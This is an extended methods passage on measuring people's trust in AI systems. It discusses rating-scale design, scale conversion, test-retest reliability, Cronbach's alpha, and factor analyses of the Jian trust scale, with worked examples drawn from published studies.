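Preston and Colman (2000) compared survey scales with two to eleven answers and one with 101. *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* (Cena, Gena and colleagues, 2017) reports that the scales with two, three or four answers were the least reliable and that people preferred those with seven, nine or ten. People thought the 101-point scale expressed their feelings best, but their answers on it were less consistent. The five or seven answers used in most trust questionnaires are therefore a sensible choice, and there is little reason to replace them with thumbs or a slider.

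### How the scale changes the rating

Cena and colleagues argue that the same opinion produces higher ratings on some response scales than on others. The correlations in the MovieLens experiment don't rule this out, because a correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall together. If every viewer gave each film one point more on a new scale, the correlation with the old ratings would be 1, even though every average had risen by a point.

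They tested their argument in three studies. The first compared the average ratings of 1,199 films on five websites with different scales. When converted to a range from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.69 on IMDb, which has ten stars, and 0.57 on FilmCrave, which has four stars with halves. On a five-star scale, these averages would be about 3.8 and 3.3. Yet the correlation between the two sites' ratings was 0.93.

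Different people use these websites, so the gap could reflect the audiences instead of the scales. The sites' averages also differ in precision. IMDb had about 97,000 ratings per film, while Filmeter, whose scale shows a cinema-goer in six moods, had about 143 and displayed only whole-number averages. This could help explain why Filmeter's ratings correlated least with the others (0.74 to 0.79).

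Cena and colleagues also fitted straight lines to predict each site's averages from another's. They take slopes other than 1 as evidence that the scales influence ratings, but random scatter also lowers a slope. If two scales differed only in how widely they spread the ratings, one of the two slopes between them would be above 1, but the slope was 0.953 for predicting IMDb's averages from Criticker's and 0.934 in the other direction.

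The second study dealt with the problem of different audiences by randomly assigning one of five scales to each visitor at the Hecht Museum in Haifa. Visitors carried an electronic guide that showed short presentations and required a rating after each one, on the same scale throughout the visit. The researchers analysed 251 visits, with an average of 14.8 ratings each. After conversion to the 0–1 range, ratings were highest with two faces, lower with three and lower still with five. Five faces and five stars gave similar averages, and three faces did not differ significantly from the numbers −1, 0 and +1. The number of possible answers therefore seems to have mattered more than their appearance.

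The museum's visitors generally enjoyed the presentations, which may explain the pattern. A visitor who mildly likes a presentation can choose the fourth of five faces, which converts to 0.75, but with only two faces must choose the happy one, which converts to 1. If the presentations had been dull, the two-face scale might have given the lowest average. A yes-or-no question is likely to cause a similar exaggeration when most people moderately trust the AI system they are asked about.

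The order and numbering of the answers can affect ratings even when the number of answers stays the same. In one of the survey experiments that Cena and colleagues review, students agreed more with statements about their college when "strongly agree" was on the left than when it was on the right. In another, average ratings were higher when the low end of the scale had negative numbers, such as −4, than when it started from 1, perhaps because people are reluctant to give anything a negative score. The questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues lists "I agree strongly" first, so it might produce slightly higher scores than it would with the answers reversed. A researcher comparing two systems should keep the order, labels and numbers the same for both.

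### Converting ratings from one scale to another

The usual way to compare ratings from different scales is to convert them to a range from 0 to 1:

converted rating = (x − 1)/(k − 1),

where k is the number of answers and x is the position of the chosen answer, counting from the lowest. Three stars out of five becomes (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. To move the result to a scale with m answers, the researcher multiplies it by m − 1 and adds 1. An average of 3.5 on a five-point trust scale becomes 2.5/4, or 0.625, and then 0.625 × 6 + 1, or 4.75, on a seven-point scale.

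Because x is an answer's position on the scale and not its printed label, the formula can convert the same label to different values. On MovieLens's half-star scale, three stars is the sixth of ten answers and converts to 5/9, or 0.56. On the whole-star scale, three stars is the third of five answers and converts to 0.5, although a viewer who gives a film three stars on both scales probably means the same thing.

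The formula also assumes that people spread their opinions over different scales in the same way. Cena and colleagues tested this in their third study, which was completed by 266 volunteers recruited through Facebook. Each volunteer thought of three films they would give two, three and four stars out of five, then rated each film on eight other scales. The researchers fitted a straight line for each scale. The table gives the average ratings that some of these lines predict, converted to the 0–1 range.

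| Scale | Two-star film | Three-star film | Four-star film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion formula | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ten stars | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Numbers from 0 to 100 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Five faces | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Four stars | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Three faces | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Two faces | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

The formula works well for converting between five-star and ten-star scales. It works badly for a two-star film on the scale from 0 to 100, where people chose about 36 instead of the predicted 25. For a three-star film, about 60% of people would choose the happier of two faces, which fits the positive tilt that Cosley and colleagues found with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The value of 1.07 for a four-star film is impossible because the happy face counts as 1. A straight line is therefore also the wrong conversion for a two-answer scale.

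These volunteers knew they were translating ratings, and many probably tried to be consistent. People who use a new scale without thinking about the old one might depart further from the formula. However, everyone saw the scales in the same order, which may have caused some of the differences.

Cena and colleagues found that their conversion equations differed from study to study, so they recommend estimating the conversion from a sample of the people whose ratings will be converted. Their Israeli volunteers, for example, gave three-star films lower ratings than the Italians did on several scales. For trust, a researcher could ask some participants to answer the same statements on both scales, in random order, and fit a line to their answers. The line would still not convert every individual's rating exactly. If half of the people who answer 4 out of 5 would answer 5 out of 7 and the other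 half 6, any equation would give both groups the same converted rating.

### Whether people give the same rating twice

Cosley and colleagues had 212 MovieLens users re-rate 40 films each as a baseline for an experiment on how displayed predictions affect ratings. The new rating matched the old one 60% of the time, and the correlation between old and new ratings was 0.70. According to Sami, users were more consistent when the site showed them an accurate prediction of their rating, though they may only have been copying the number on the screen.

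The percentage of identical ratings is easy to understand but depends on the scale. Someone answering at random would repeat an answer half the time on a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale and a fifth of the time on a five-star scale. Merging four and five stars into "like" would also hide every change between them. A coarse scale can therefore produce more identical answers while carrying less information, so percentages from scales of different lengths are not comparable. A change from three stars to four also lowers the percentage as much as a change from one to five.

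Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, found much higher correlations. They asked 118 people to rate 100 films on three occasions, with at least a day between the first two and at least 15 days between the second and third. The correlations were:

- 0.8986 between the first and second occasions
- 0.9028 between the second and third
- 0.8783 between the first and third.

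The third occasion allows researchers to separate random error from real changes of opinion, which a single test-retest correlation cannot do.

The sociologist David Heise published a way to separate the two in 1969. Suppose that the reliability R is the same on every occasion and that random errors on different occasions are unrelated. Let s12 be the correlation between people's real opinions on the first and second occasions, and define s23 and s13 in the same way. Random error weakens each observed correlation by the factor R, so

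r12 = R × s12, r23 = R × s23 and r13 = R × s13.

Heise also assumed that opinions drift step by step, so that people's first opinions help predict their third only through their second. In that case, s13 = s12 × s23. Multiplying the first two observed correlations and dividing by the third cancels the drift:

r12 × r23 / r13 = (R × s12 × R × s23) / (R × s12 × s23) = R.

For the film ratings, this gives 0.8986 × 0.9028 / 0.8783, or 0.924, so about 92% of the variation in ratings was not random error. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the random error would have a standard deviation of about a third of a star.

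The same equations give the stability of the opinions themselves. It was 0.8783/0.9028, or 0.973, between the first two occasions, which were a day apart, and 0.8783/0.8986, or 0.977, between the last two, which were two weeks apart. This is a little suspicious, because tastes should change more in two weeks than in a day. Perhaps people needed a first round to get used to the task, which would appear in the formula as a change of opinion.

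Memory is a more serious problem. A viewer who hesitates between three and four stars, picks four and remembers it the next day will pick four again. The error in the first rating then reappears in the second, and the formula counts it as part of the viewer's opinion, so 0.924 is probably too high.

### Why the two studies differ

If the ratings in Cosley and colleagues' experiment were as reliable as those in the later one, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that the stability of people's opinions was only 0.76 (0.70/0.924). Opinions probably changed more because the MovieLens users re-rated films after much longer gaps. Some users may have seen a film again in the meantime, or seen better ones that made it look worse. They were also less likely to remember their original ratings.

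Cosley and colleagues also used only films from the middle of the rating scale, where ratings are least stable. When people rate a film a second time, those who hate it will usually give it one star again, but those who find it passable may give it two, three or four.

Leaving out the best and worst films would lower the correlation even if random error were the same for every film. Suppose the stable part of the ratings has a variance of 1.25 across a broad range of films and random error has a variance of 0.25. Reliability is then 1.25/1.50, or 0.83. If a narrower range of films reduces the stable variance to 0.50, reliability falls to 0.50/0.75, or 0.67, although people rate just as carefully as before.

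This makes it risky to apply either figure to trust. Amatriain and colleagues correlated ratings of 100 films, and much of the variation must have come from differences between good and bad films. In a typical trust study everyone rates the same system, so all the variation comes from differences between people. If most users of a skin-cancer aid answer 5 or 6 out of 7, the stable differences between them are small, and even a small random error will make reliability low. Reliability depends on the people and things in a study as well as on the scale, so researchers have to estimate it again for each new use.

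Film sites can also help people rate consistently. *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* (2013) tested both tags that remind users what a film was like and examples of films they had already rated. Showing people their earlier trust ratings might make new ones more consistent too, since they could decide whether their trust had risen or fallen since the last answer. But the new rating would not be independent of the old one, so the researcher could not use the pair to estimate reliability.

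### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Researchers who develop trust questionnaires usually report a different kind of reliability, called Cronbach's alpha, because they can calculate it from a single sitting. It measures internal consistency. For a questionnaire with k statements,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score).

If answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the statements' variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1.

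In an invented example, four users rate three trust statements from 1 to 7.

| User | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The statements' variances add up to 4.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 4.5/10.5), or 0.86. Most researchers would consider this good.

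A week later, the users answer again. The system has not changed, but Ana and Dev now give each other's earlier answers, as do Ben and Chloe. Alpha is still 0.86 because the table contains the same four rows of numbers under different names. However, the correlation between the users' total scores in the two weeks is −0.95, so anyone who used the first week's scores to identify the most trusting users would have chosen the wrong people.

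Real answers rarely change so neatly, but alpha can still miss instability because all its data come from one moment. Anything that affects every answer at that moment makes the answers correlate. A user who has just seen the aid make a mistake may rate every statement lower, and this counts as consistency when alpha is calculated.

Alpha also rises with the number of statements, and near-duplicates such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable" raise it further without covering anything new. Alpha can be high even when the statements measure more than one thing, so researchers use factor analysis to check for this.

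For split-half reliability, the researcher divides the statements into two halves, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and estimates reliability from the correlation between the two half-scores. This method also can't show whether ratings stay stable over time, because both halves come from the same sitting.

### Retesting trust questionnaires

There is little test-retest evidence for questionnaires about trust in automation or AI. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* found the Jian scale in 17 of the 128 articles, more than any other questionnaire. Even this scale was not comprehensively validated until 2025, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

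Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, translated the Jian scale and tested it on samples of 310 and 508 adults. They found alphas of 0.89 and 0.85 and split-half reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.87, described the scale as reliable, and recommended that future studies examine test-retest reliability. The HRI Scale Database reviews questionnaires with a checklist that calls for "a measure of reliability", a criterion that Körber's questionnaire meets. The checklist gives only alpha and similar statistics as examples, which may encourage researchers to stop at internal consistency.

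Some researchers give the same trust questionnaire repeatedly, but usually to measure change. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* used 14 statements at five points during an experiment to track how trust in a robot changed. Low correlations between these occasions would not show that the questionnaire was unreliable, because the robot's behaviour gave people reasons to trust it more or less.

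Trust can change even when nothing goes wrong. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, used it on the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A retest between the sixth and seventh drives would therefore have been much easier to interpret than one between the first and second, which would have mixed random error with the effect of what the drivers had learned.

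The closest evidence comes from questionnaires on related subjects. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) presents 18 questions about how people see machines they talk to, including how human-like the machines seem. People answered the questions three times. Their human-likeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 between the first and second times, 12 weeks apart, and 0.80 between the second and third, four weeks apart. Opinions about conversational machines therefore seem moderately stable over a few months, at least among people willing to come back twice, who may be more conscientious than average and answer more consistently.

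*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) has a design for checking that ratings repeat, which trust researchers could copy. Its questionnaire has 13 statements about how critically people use AI. One group of 92 people answered it twice, a week apart, and another group of 122 answered it twice, two weeks apart. The researchers chose gaps long enough for people to forget their first answers but short enough for their habits to stay much the same. They also calculated beforehand that they needed at least 90 people for a precise estimate.

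They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, in a form that counts a shift in everyone's answers as disagreement. Suppose five users give trust ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a week later each gives a rating one point lower. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.83. Neither statistic can show whether the users answered inconsistently or the system got worse.

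To rule out the second explanation, a researcher has to keep the system the same. People could rate a written description or a recording of the system at work, then rate the same material again two weeks later. If people use the system themselves, the researcher would need to prevent software updates, wait until users are experienced, and record any errors they meet between ratings. With a third round of ratings, the researcher could use Heise's formula, provided that people are not just repeating remembered answers.

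Repeating a long questionnaire also encourages people to answer without reading it. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) recommends a ten-statement version for repeated use because people who see the same 20 statements every time may develop a "mindless response set". If they answer 5 to everything each time, both alpha and the test-retest correlation may be high. Including some statements of distrust makes these people easier to find, since an attentive user would rarely agree equally that a system is dependable and that it is deceptive.

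## Checking that the questionnaire measures trust

Repeatable ratings may still measure something other than trust, so researchers also check their validity, which they can only do indirectly. They compare the questionnaire's statements with a definition of trust, study how the answers group together, compare the scores with other measures, and change the system to see whether the scores change too. They also test whether the statements work the same way in different groups of people. Researchers have run most of these checks on the Jian scale, and they disagree about whether to average its 12 answers into one score.

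### Whether the statements cover trust

A researcher needs a definition of trust to judge whether a questionnaire covers it, but reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found none in the paper that introduced the Jian scale. One solution is to use Lee and See's definition, which refers to the person's goals, uncertainty and possible losses. The Jian scale's statement "The system is dependable" clearly fits this definition. "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome" is the only statement about what the person could lose. "I am familiar with the system" fits no part of the definition.

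Several experts can independently match the statements to a definition, and the researcher can then rewrite or drop any they disagree on. Keeping the definition in mind also helps when shortening a questionnaire. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a questionnaire about thoughts and feelings, with some statements expressing trust and others distrust. Its short form has four statements, one for each combination of thought or feeling with trust or distrust. The CSIRO short form of the Jian scale, by contrast, has no statement about integrity.

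### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis explains the correlations between answers using a few unobserved quantities, called factors. If people's trust in an aid influences their answers to both "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable", those answers will rise and fall together. A statement's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them, usually between 0 and 1. When one factor is the only reason two answers are related, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

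This rule lets a reader check by hand whether one factor is enough for four statements. The correlations below come from *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024). They analysed 503 copies of the Jian scale completed by 91 people, who had worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. The distrust ratings are reversed, so all the correlations are positive.

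| | Deceptive | Underhanded | Dependable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underhanded | 0.758 | | |
| Dependable | 0.504 | 0.483 | |
| Reliable | 0.482 | 0.458 | 0.901 |

There are three ways to split the four statements into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives:

- deceptive–underhanded and dependable–reliable: 0.758 × 0.901 = 0.68
- deceptive–dependable and underhanded–reliable: 0.504 × 0.458 = 0.23
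- deceptive–reliable and underhanded–dependable: 0.482 × 0.483 = 0.23.

One factor cannot explain these answers. If it did, each of the three products would equal the four loadings multiplied together, but the products differ.

Now suppose that one factor underlies the distrust statements, another underlies the trust statements, and the correlation between the two factors is c. The correlation between a distrust statement and a trust statement is then the product of their loadings and c. Each of the smaller products contains two such correlations, so c² is about 0.23/0.68, or 0.34, and c is about 0.58. Wright and colleagues estimated c at 0.56 using all 12 statements.

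Researchers use software to analyse a whole questionnaire in this way. In exploratory factor analysis, they choose the number of factors based on the data. One common rule is to keep every factor that accounts for more variation than a single statement. In the Army data, the three largest factors accounted for as much variation as 7.2, 2.0 and 0.6 statements, so researchers following the rule would keep the first two.

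In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which statements belong to which factor. The software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and fit figures describe the differences that remain:

- SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts.
- CFI (comparative fit index) shows how much better the model does than one in which all the statements are unrelated. A perfect score is 1.
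- RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit while allowing for the size of the sample and the complexity of the model.

The formula for RMSEA is

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))],

where χ² is the total misfit, N is the number of responses, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the model estimates. Twelve statements have 78 variances and covariances. A one-factor model estimates 12 loadings and 12 error variances, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. Adding a second, correlated factor uses up one more.

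Many researchers follow Hu and Bentler's 1999 guidelines and look for an SRMR of at most 0.08, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06. These are rules of thumb, and a model can meet some of them but not others.

### One score or two for the Jian scale

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale because they found correlations between them of −0.95 to −0.96. As Wright and colleagues explain, participants in that study rated how closely each of a set of words was related to trust and to distrust. A word close in meaning to "trust" will naturally be far from "distrust", so the correlations reflect the meanings of the words and don't show whether a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

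Spain and colleagues tested the finished questionnaire in 2008. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the questionnaire after each of three trials. A model with two correlated factors, trust and distrust, fitted their answers better than a model with one factor or two uncorrelated factors. Perrig and colleagues also found separate trust and distrust factors in 2023, using an AI system that estimated property values. That system was always trustworthy, so the study could not test how the questionnaire works when an AI deserves distrust.

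Scharowski and colleagues, including Perrig, designed a larger study to fill this gap. They showed 1,485 American adults two videos each, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. In the bad videos, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. Participants completed the Jian scale after each video, for a total of 2,970 responses. The scale's wording was changed from "the system" to "the AI".

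| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | below 0.06 | at most 0.08 | at least 0.95 |
| One factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |

The two-factor model clearly fits better, but its RMSEA is still far above the guideline, so something besides the two factors affects how the answers group together. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven trust statements and the five distrust statements separately. They strongly advise against reversing the distrust ratings or calculating an overall score.

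Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70. Much of this came from differences between the four videos, since a bad performance by the AI lowers trust and raises distrust. After removing the differences between the videos' average scores, the correlation among people who watched the same video is about −0.46, so how much one of them trusted the AI would be a poor guide to how much they distrusted it.

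In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the CSIRO researchers also found two factors but viewed the single score more favourably. In their first study, of 270 people, exploratory analysis separated the trust statements from the distrust statements, except that "I am wary of the system" loaded on both factors (0.40 and 0.48). In their second study, also of 270 people, a two-factor model had adequate to good fit, and it fitted best with the "wary" statement among the distrust statements. They still judged the whole scale valid and reliable, partly because its Cronbach's alpha was 0.94.

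A high alpha is weak evidence that the statements should be combined into a single score. Suppose any two trust statements have a correlation of 0.7, as do any two distrust statements, but the correlation between a trust statement and a distrust statement is 0. The 12 statements then measure two unrelated things, yet alpha for the whole scale is 0.85. If the correlation between the two kinds of statement is 0.4, alpha rises to 0.93.

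The CSIRO researchers also found that the overall score was higher for systems that performed better or behaved with more integrity, and that it predicted people's intention to follow the system's recommendations. But a score that combines trust with reversed distrust could pass these tests whether it measures one thing or two, so the results do not conflict with the factor analyses, which show how the answers group. The CSIRO results show that the average of those answers is still useful for some purposes.

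The CSIRO researchers also suggest that a broader trust factor may underlie the two narrower ones. Their data cannot settle this, because a broader factor would only have to explain the correlation between the two narrower factors, and it could do so whatever the value of that correlation.

Wright and colleagues calculated both an overall score and separate trust and distrust scores for 20 people who had used target-recognition software in four scenarios. In one scenario the software showed what it had learned from the person's input, and in another the person had to fill in the missing parts of its reasoning. Average trust was lower in the second of these (4.50 versus 5.16), and average distrust was higher (2.55 versus 2.14). The difference was statistically significant for the overall score but not for either separate score. Wright and colleagues consider separate scores more informative,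 but splitting the scale made an effect harder to detect in this small sample.

Their data cleaning may have removed some of the evidence on whether trust and distrust can coexist. They discarded a questionnaire as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. Some of the people who answered this way were probably careless. But someone who answers 6 to most of the trust statements and most of the distrust statements might sincerely feel both.

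### Whether distrust is a separate attitude

Finding two factors in the answers does not prove that people have separate attitudes of trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues argue that the two can be separate, and imagine a person who has seen a chatbot write good poems but get scientific references wrong. This person uses the chatbot for poems but checks every reference, so both their trust and distrust are high. Someone who knows nothing about chatbots may be low on both.

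An overall score can hide the difference between such people. Suppose one user answers 6 to all 12 Jian statements. Their five distrust ratings each become 2 when reversed, so their score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or 4.3. A more neutral user who answers 4 to every trust statement and averages 3.2 on the distrust statements before reversal also scores 4.3. For this reason, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust in AI, criticises reversing distrust ratings and adding them to trust ratings.

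However, trust alone can also explain the chatbot example. The person trusts the chatbot a lot with poems and very little with references, which Lee and See call specificity. Separate questions about the two tasks would show this without any measure of distrust.

*Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) describes a more general objection by Schoorman and colleagues, who see little value in treating trust and distrust separately if the two are opposites. They also complain that researchers who claim to measure distrust have merely reversed measures of trust.

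Negative wording alone could produce the second factor. People may misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, and such errors would affect all the negative statements together. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that mixing positive and negative statements has distorted the factors in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites. The Jian scale is especially vulnerable because its first five statements are all negative and the other seven are all positive, so the two groups differ in position as well as wording.

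One detail in the Army data fits this explanation. A system with integrity should not be deceptive, so ratings of "The system has integrity" should correlate strongly with the reversed "deceptive" ratings. That correlation was only 0.37, whereas integrity and reliability ratings correlated at 0.80. The answers seem to have grouped by tone more than by subject, though participants may have taken a machine's "integrity" to mean that it works properly.

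Scharowski and colleagues offer evidence on the other side. They asked participants about 20 positive and negative emotions and compared the averages with the Jian scores:

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative emotions | −0.32 | 0.46 |

Distrust is more strongly correlated with negative emotions than trust is. If distrust were simply reversed trust with more random error, its correlations would have the opposite signs and all be weaker by the same proportion. But the emotion questions also use positive and negative words. A person who tends to avoid high numbers for negative words would score low on both distrust and negative emotions, so these correlations don't rule out an effect of wording.

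A better test would vary the subject of the statements independently of whether they are worded positively or negatively. A researcher could add statements such as "The system is honest" and "The system is unreliable", shuffle the order, and see which answers group together. If answers to "honest" group with reverse-scored answers to "deceptive", the subject matters more. If they group with answers to "reliable", the wording matters more.

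Changing the response format doesn't settle the question. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) uses a semantic differential scale, in which each item has opposite words at its two ends. This avoids separate negative statements, but a person who marks a point between "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" can't rate the agent high on both.

Until someone runs a better test, researchers should report trust and distrust scores separately and describe the distrust score as answers to distrust statements. They can add the overall score if they need to compare their results with older studies.

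### Agreement with other measures of trust

People who score high on one measure of trust should also score high on others. Scharowski and colleagues compared the Jian scores with questionnaires about trust in the situation shown in the video. The correlation was 0.85 for the trust score and −0.78 for the distrust score. The videos also inflate these correlations, because a bad performance lowers both kinds of trust rating.

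The CSIRO researchers expected people who readily trust machines or other people to have higher Jian scores. Readiness to trust machines was fairly consistently related to the scores, though less consistently when the system performed badly. Readiness to trust people mostly had no significant relationship with the scores. This failed prediction could mean that the questionnaire is bad or that the theory behind the prediction is wrong. The theory seems more doubtful here, since there is little evidence that trust in other people carries over to AI.

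Two studies from 2026 let us compare single questions with longer questionnaires, though participants mainly rated a human expert who sometimes had help from AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some of them, the adviser missed an invalid course choice. Either the adviser later found the mistake in a rule book or an AI assistant pointed it out, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

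Participants then rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100 and answered a 16-question inventory about the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence. They also rated three statements about trusting and relying on the adviser. All these ratings were lower after an error.

In another study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine they were patients and watch a technician scan a leg for blood clots. The researchers used nearly the same questions and combined the results with those from the advising study. The table shows averages from all 323 people, adjusted to give equal weight to both settings and to the different forms of AI help. The last column gives the difference as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

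| Rating of the human expert | Questions | With errors | Without errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 100 | 1 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 11% |
| "Is trustworthy", from 1 to 7 | 1 | 5.29 | 5.90 | 10% |
| Expertise | 7 | 5.05 | 5.81 | 13% |
| Integrity | 5 | 5.68 | 6.10 | 7% |
| Benevolence | 4 | 5.58 | 5.91 | 6% |

The single questions agree well with the longer measures on the direction of the effect. The effect on the single questions is closest in size to the effect on expertise, which makes sense because the experts made mistakes but did nothing dishonest or unkind.

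Agreement between the measures was weaker when the researchers compared ways of using AI during the medical scan. Participants saw a technician whose AI monitored the scan automatically, one whose AI helped only when asked, or one who worked without AI. This difference had a significant effect on perceived expertise and on the 100-point question, but not on perceived integrity or benevolence. The effect on the 7-point rating of "The technician is trustworthy" just missed significance (p = 0.055), although that item is almost the same as the 100-point question (p = 0.009). A significant result on only one of two questions is therefore not enough to show that they measure different things.

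These comparisons are between group averages, and errors could lower the average on both measures even if different people gave the low ratings on each. Testing whether a single question can replace a questionnaire also requires the correlation between the two among people who saw the same thing, which neither study reports. The studies also give no direct evidence about single ratings of AI, because participants used the 100-point question only for the human expert.

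### Telling trust apart from other things

Trust scores should also not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that trust scores correlated at 0.59 with how important people said generative AI was to them and at 0.44 with how often they used it. These figures are plausible for related but different things. If the correlation with frequency of use had been 0.95, the questionnaire would have added little to a question about use.

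The same check can show whether two parts of a questionnaire should be scored separately. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, described a new chatbot to 403 American adults as either American or Chinese. Before talking to it, participants rated 11 statements about its benevolence, integrity and competence.

Liu and colleagues compared a model with three factors, one for each of these qualities, with a model that combined benevolence and integrity. The fit figures could not decide between them:

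| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.955 |
| Three factors | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.957 |

They therefore compared the correlation between the benevolence and integrity factors with how well each factor explained its own statements. Squaring a statement's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains. The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of these shares across a factor's statements. Two factors count as distinct on this test if the square root of each one's AVE is larger than the correlation between them.

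- For benevolence, the square root of the AVE was 0.814, so the factor explained 0.814², or 66%, of the variance in its statements.
- For integrity, it was 0.899, so the factor explained 81%.
- The correlation between the two factors was 0.966, so they shared 93% of their variance.

The two factors had more in common with each other than with their own statements. If they were scored separately, the difference between the scores would mostly be random error, so Liu and colleagues combined them into "human-like trust" and called the competence score "functionality trust".

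Liu and colleagues then improved the model by allowing for the similar wording of two benevolence statements, one about caring for people's well-being and one about sincere concern for users' problems. The final χ² was 139.8 with 42 degrees of freedom, so RMSEA was √[(139.8 − 42)/(42 × 402)], or 0.076. They call the fit excellent, although this RMSEA is above Hu and Bentler's guideline. They made the change after seeing where the model fitted badly, so the model might fit a new sample less well.

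Scoring human-like trust and functionality trust separately proved useful. People who thought the chatbot was Chinese gave it lower human-like trust scores than those who thought it was American, but the two groups' functionality trust scores were almost identical. Averaging all 11 statements would have made the difference look smaller and hidden that it was in human-like trust.

The result does not show that benevolence and integrity are always the same. Participants had read only a short description and had no evidence that the chatbot had one quality without the other. People who had used a recommender that openly favoured its own products might well rate its honesty and its concern for them differently.

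Trust ratings may also overlap with questions about intentions. In the first two CSIRO studies, a set of predictors that included the Jian score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system. This is good evidence that the score predicts intentions, but it suggests that "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" may be nearly the same question. The CSIRO researchers recommend further studies that measure behaviour.

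### Changing the system's trustworthiness

If a system becomes less trustworthy and people can see this, their trust scores should fall. Average scores in the study by Scharowski and colleagues changed a great deal:

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The bad chatbot and the bad car got nearly the same scores on the Jian scale, even though participants rated the risk at 46 out of 100 for the chatbot and 89 for the car. The scores seem to depend much more on how well an AI performs than on how serious a failure could be. This suits a measure of attitude, but two systems with the same score may differ greatly in how dangerous they are to rely on.

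In the CSIRO researchers' first study, describing a system as performing well instead of badly raised Jian scores by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the application. In their second study, differences in integrity had similar or larger effects.

Their third study, of 182 people, compared the full scale with the three-statement short form. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* gives these averages for a virtual assistant:

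| Questionnaire | Poor performance | Good performance | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Short form | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |

Scores on the short form change more than scores on the full questionnaire, probably because all the short form's statements are about confidence, reliability and trust. A reader who learns that an assistant gives poor recommendations has little reason to call it deceptive or underhanded, and low ratings on those statements keep the full questionnaire's trust score higher. The two versions' scores for the same badly performing assistant can therefore differ by 0.8 points, so researchers should not treat the versions as interchangeable.

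All these differences are large and obvious. A questionnaire that can distinguish a chatbot that says the sky is brown from one that is always right may not be sensitive enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%. People would also like a chatbot less if it talked nonsense, so a falling score does not show that the questionnaire measures trust rather than general liking.

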